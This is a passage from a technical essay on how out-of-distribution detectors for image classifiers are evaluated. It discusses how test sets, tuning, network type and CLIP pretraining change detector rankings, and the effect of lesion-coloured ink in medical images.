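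| Borrowed images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | ODIN, tuned | Mahalanobis, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 |
| STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 89.3 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 96.2 | 94.3 |
| **Mean of all five** | 80.4 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 87.2 | 85.7 |
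| **Mean without SVHN** | 80.4 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 |

Without tuning, Mahalanobis has the highest mean, but only because of its result on SVHN, the house-number dataset. Leaving out SVHN puts ODIN first. The means are only about a point apart either way. The detectors differ more on individual datasets. Mahalanobis is nearly seven points ahead of ODIN on SVHN but comes last on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

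Tajwar and colleagues also built two toy examples, which suggest that such reversals are more than an accident of training. In the first, the two known classes are clusters of points around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the unknown class lies around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier separates the known classes and is more confident about points further from its boundary. The unknown points lie beyond the second class, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any known point. As a result, MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%.

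In the second example, most points of each known class form a wide ring, but a few stray points of one class lie near (−0.8, −0.8). The unknown class lies around (0, 0), close to the boundary, so MSP gets 100%. The distance detector gets only 32.5%, because the unknown points are close to the stray ones, while neighbours on a ring are fairly far apart. The distance detector gets 100% again if it averages the distances to all training points of each class and uses the lowest average. Two detectors that both measure distance can therefore get very different results on the same points.

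The ranking of the detectors also depends on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the training images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only 3 of the 16 pairs, compared with 12 with the full training set. Mahalanobis has to estimate how all the features vary together, which takes many images.

### How tuning adds to the problem

Tuning on the test images raised ODIN's AUROC on the house numbers from 81.2% to 96.2% and moved ODIN ahead of Mahalanobis in the five-set mean. It helped most with the images that looked least like the training data. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which contain unfamiliar objects, it changed nothing for either detector. A paper that reported only the tuned means would include a gain of nearly six points for ODIN, none of it from those two sets.

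Settings that work well in one experiment don't always work in another. The input alteration that worked best for ODIN on SVHN after training on all of the CIFAR-100 training images gave very poor results after training on a tenth of them, and vice versa. But when Liang and colleagues tuned settings for their DenseNet on noise, those settings worked just as well on Tiny ImageNet patches. Each comparison therefore has to be checked for distortion from tuning.

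In 2018, Shafaei and colleagues proposed a stricter protocol, in which the outliers used for tuning and testing come from different datasets. A detector can then be tuned to outliers in general, but not to the appearance of the test set. This works only if the datasets differ substantially. Tuning on uniform noise and testing on Gaussian noise would technically follow the protocol, but the two are so similar that the test would hardly be stricter.

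In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tune and test detectors on different classes, but sometimes take both sets of images from the same source. For CIFAR classifiers, they tune on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and test on the others. For ImageNet classifiers, they tune on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and test on the rest of that collection, among other sets. The tuned settings could therefore still suit the look of Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O images. This is less of a concern with NINCO and the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, because neither is used for tuning.

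The ranking of detectors trained with outliers also depends on the test set. In OpenOOD, Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD score of any method for CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, but its auxiliary images resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. Its far-OOD score is 81.4%, lower than that of relative Mahalanobis (82.9%), which doesn't train on outliers.

### The order of detectors in OpenOOD

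According to the front page of OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), more than 100 papers in six years had left it unclear which detectors work, because evaluations varied so much between papers. OpenOOD runs all detectors on the same networks and test sets, so differences in their results no longer come from the set-up.

For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD score averages results on NINCO and the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and the far-OOD score averages results on the iNaturalist plants, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives AUROCs in percent for a ResNet-50. The ranks are among the 19 detectors that have published scores and work on an already trained classifier. ReAct caps unusually high feature values before computing a score.

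| Detector | Near-OOD | Rank | Far-OOD | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2 | 1 | 95.7 | 1 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 2 | 93.7 | 2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 4 | 86.4 | 14 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 7 | 85.2 | 15 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 8 | 89.5 | 9 (tied) |
| ViM | 72.1 | 14 | 92.7 | 3 |
| KNN | 71.1 | 15 | 90.2 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 17 | 74.3 | 17 |

ASH ranks first for this network on both the near and far sets. Below the top two, the order changes a great deal. ViM ranks third on the far sets, seven points ahead of MSP, but fourteenth on the near sets, four points behind MSP.

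This is probably because ViM detects features that lie outside the usual directions. A close-up of an unfamiliar surface can easily produce such features, but an unfamiliar seal probably produces much the same features as a sea lion. Feature-based detectors don't always have this weakness, since ViM did well on NINCO with a pretrained ViT.

The near-OOD ranking is also flawed. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and these distort the gaps between detectors, as they do on Places. Near-OOD scores are probably still a better guide than far-OOD scores to how well a detector handles new kinds of object, but small differences between near-OOD scores mean little.

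A detector's good rank on one training set does not carry over to another. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, ASH scores 75.3% on the near sets and 78.5% on the far sets, more than 12 points below MSP on both. With CIFAR-100, MSP scores higher on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far sets (77.8%), although the far sets are supposed to be easier.

### Averages with and without Textures

Feature-based detectors tend to do best on Textures, so leaving it out is a simple way to check a ranking. In the results that Huang and Li published for their ImageNet ResNet, MSP wrongly accepted an average of 77.0% of the images across the four sets, and Mahalanobis, a feature-based detector, accepted 81.7%. Without Textures, the averages are 75.0% for MSP and 91.5% for Mahalanobis. MSP is better in both cases, but its lead grows from about 5 points to more than 16.

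Removing Textures from OpenOOD's ImageNet sets would probably put Energy, a logit-based detector, ahead of ViM. Weighting the near and far group averages by the number of sets gives ViM a mean AUROC of 84.4% over all five sets and Energy 84.0%, so ViM's total lead is about 2 points. On the three far sets alone, its leads add up to 9.6 points. If more than 2 of those points come from Textures, Energy would be ahead without it. ViM would stay ahead only if Textures were an unusually weak far set for it, which seems unlikely given how feature-based detectors usually perform there.

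A more recent detector shows the same sensitivity on CIFAR-10. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) introduced RAS, which edits an image's features before computing the Energy score. It replaces the largest feature value with the average largest value among ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. If the averages are 9, 4 and 1, features of 2, 20 and 5 become 1, 9 and 4.

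The next table shows how many points of AUROC RAS adds to Energy, from the breakdown by test set that Guglielmo and Masana publish.

| Training data | All sets | Without Textures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.9 | +2.6 |

On CIFAR-10, RAS is better than Energy when Textures is one of the test sets and worse when it is left out, although both differences are too small to matter much. On CIFAR-100, about two thirds of RAS's total gain over Energy comes from Textures. The gain on ImageNet barely depends on Textures, so it looks more reliable, but RAS is still 0.8 points worse than Energy on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the most difficult of the five sets.

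### Test sets and scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers differ in which sets they use. Meza De la Jara and colleagues still used the four-set test in 2025. Guglielmo and Masana follow OpenOOD, which for ImageNet keeps iNaturalist and Textures from the four-set test but replaces SUN and Places with NINCO, OpenImage-O and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Karmacharya and colleagues use the same five sets and add handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. The four-set test is clearly no longer the only standard, though these papers are too few to show how common each choice is.

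A detector's score depends heavily on the test set. The method of Meza De la Jara and colleagues averages 93.5% on the four older sets. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, SCALE is the best detector for a ResNet-50, averaging 90.4% over OpenOOD's five sets. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* reports 77.2% for SCALE on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark alone, not far below the highest score that the known objects in that set allow. NINCO gives a fairer comparison, and SAID, by Karmacharya and colleagues, scores eight points lower on it than on Textures.

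Better training can help with the difficult sets. AugMix, which trains a classifier on randomly distorted and blended versions of its images, raised ASH's near-OOD score in OpenOOD from 78.2% to 82.2%. ASH's far-OOD score, already 95.7%, rose by only 0.3 points. A researcher who tested only on the far-OOD sets would have concluded that AugMix made almost no difference.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of test set. The table gives mean AUROCs, in percent, over the same five test sets for three classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. ASH-S is a version of ASH that removes the smaller feature values and enlarges the rest.

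| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 87.2 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-S | 89.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 90.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 86.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

ASH-S is one of the best detectors on the ResNet and far worse than chance on the ViT. Guglielmo and Masana tuned its setting on held-out outliers, so poor tuning is not the explanation. The problem is the multiplier that ASH-S and SCALE apply to the features:

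e^r, where r = (sum of all feature values) / (sum of the largest ones)

The ratio r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the large ones, and each feature is multiplied by e^r. The features of a ResNet-50 are never negative, so r is at least 1. For example, if the values are 0, 1, 2 and 7 and only the 7 counts as large, r is 10/7 and the multiplier is 4.2. ConvNeXt and ViT features can be negative. If the values are −16, −3, 2 and 8 and only the 8 counts as large, r is −9/8 and the multiplier is 0.32, so the features shrink instead of growing and the formula no longer measures what its designers intended.

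Someone who chose SCALE for a ViT after reading only the ResNet column would get worse results than with plain Energy. However good the test images were, they would need results for their own type of network to discover this.

### Detectors built on CLIP

A class missing from the training labels is usually new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K, but this isn't true of CLIP. An avocado counts as OOD if "avocado" isn't among the test's class names, even though CLIP's training data may well include many captioned photographs of avocados, and perhaps the test images themselves.

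Whether CLIP's pretraining on similar images makes a test unfair depends on what the researcher claims. If a company plans to use CLIP in a photo app, most of the unfamiliar things that users photograph will also be common on the web, so the test resembles the real task. A detector's score on that test is much weaker evidence that it can flag something its network has never encountered. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) left CLIP out of their experiments in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* because they thought its pretraining probably included their public medical and industrial images, or similar ones.

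Zhang and colleagues compared three ViTs of the same size: CLIP using only the ImageNet class names, DINOv2 with a simple classifier trained on top, and a ViT trained on ImageNet in the usual way. They used MSP and Max-Logit as detectors. CLIP was much better than the ordinary ViT on the far sets, but the results on the near sets were mixed. DINOv2 was better than the ordinary ViT on both. Zhang and colleagues thought it was too early to judge CLIP because hardly any detectors had been designed for it.

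We can't tell from these results how much of CLIP's advantage comes from familiarity with the test images. The closest evidence comes from NINCO's fur seals. The best detector accepted nearly all of them as in-distribution, although its network had probably learned from labelled fur seals in pretraining, so familiarity with a class evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject it. A direct test would need photographs of things that didn't exist when the developers collected CLIP's training data.

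### Grouping test sets by measured distance

Researchers usually sort test sets into near and far by judgment or by difficulty. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) instead computed CLIP features for the training data and each OOD set, then measured the distance between them in four ways. Two measures compare the overall distributions of features, one measures the angle between an image and the nearest class average, and one compares the images with the names of the known classes. They then used a clustering program to sort the OOD sets into near, mid and far.

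A test set's distance depends on the in-distribution dataset it is compared with. The SVHN house numbers were classed as mid-distance from the CIFAR datasets but far from Tiny ImageNet. Three versions of CLIP gave largely the same order of test sets on the first three measures, but not on the comparison with class names. For ImageNet, the same procedure produced only two groups.

The best detectors changed with the test set's distance from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores that use the margin between classes did best on near sets, and scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. This agrees with the results for ViM in OpenOOD. On vision transformers fine-tuned on the training data, different detectors did best, mainly those that measure how poorly a limited set of feature directions can reconstruct an image's features.

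Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict good detectors for a new network without any OOD images. They measured how tightly its training features gather around one centre per class and how evenly those centres are spread, a pattern called neural collapse. They trained a simple model to produce a shortlist of detectors from eight such measurements, using one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, and tested it on another, ResNet-18. The shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available detector than the strongest single detector did. This comparison favours the shortlist, though, because they judge it by its best member, which a user would still have to identify.

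The measured distances are more consistent than personal judgment, but they don't separate content from appearance. Two of the four measures don't use the classes, so a set could count as far because of its photographic style. And if CLIP is the detector under test, the same network would both sort the test sets and be evaluated on them.

### Ink that resembles the lesion

The labels "near" and "far" are also based on the assumption that images less like the training data are easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues found the opposite in some medical and industrial images. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without pen marks or colour charts, and then tested 40 detectors on photographs that had them. Most detectors were better at flagging marks in colours similar to the lesions, such as red. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher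 for red ink than for black. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

The ranking of detectors can change with the colour of the ink. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, for two detectors on skin photographs and on photographs of pills and metal nuts from a factory-inspection dataset.

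| Images | KNN, similar ink | KNN, other ink | GradNorm, similar ink | GradNorm, other ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 85.7 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 72.4 |
| Pills | 93.3 | 86.2 | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| Metal nuts | 71.0 | 36.9 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

On the skin images, KNN scored ten points higher than GradNorm when the ink resembled the lesion and two points lower when it didn't. The reversal was much larger on the metal nuts, but that test has only 16 images with ink. Across the two skin tests, feature-based detectors scored an average of 7.1 points lower when the marks didn't resemble the lesions, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors that rely mainly on the end of the network.

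The red and black marks might have differed in some other way, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally and again found lower scores for dissimilar colours with most detectors. They also trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright in chest X-rays, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Mahalanobis detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, Mahalanobis detected the dark squares better. The squares were the same in both experiments, so this is strong evidence that detection depends on the part of the image the classifier has learned to use.

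Ink is a covariate shift, since the lesion underneath still belongs to one of the two classes. The classifier's accuracy still fell by about 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. A clinic would therefore want to know about the marks that most detectors are worse at finding, even though one could argue that a detector should ignore ink.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences lie mostly along feature directions that already vary a lot in the training data. The Mahalanobis detector gives these directions little weight, so a large change in colour adds little to its score. When they removed the five directions that responded most to colour, the gap between similar and dissimilar ink narrowed for several feature-based detectors. They identified the directions using colour charts and tested the correction on ink, but both sets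 of images came from the same collection of skin photographs. The correction may not carry over to marks that differ from the lesion in shape or texture rather than colour.
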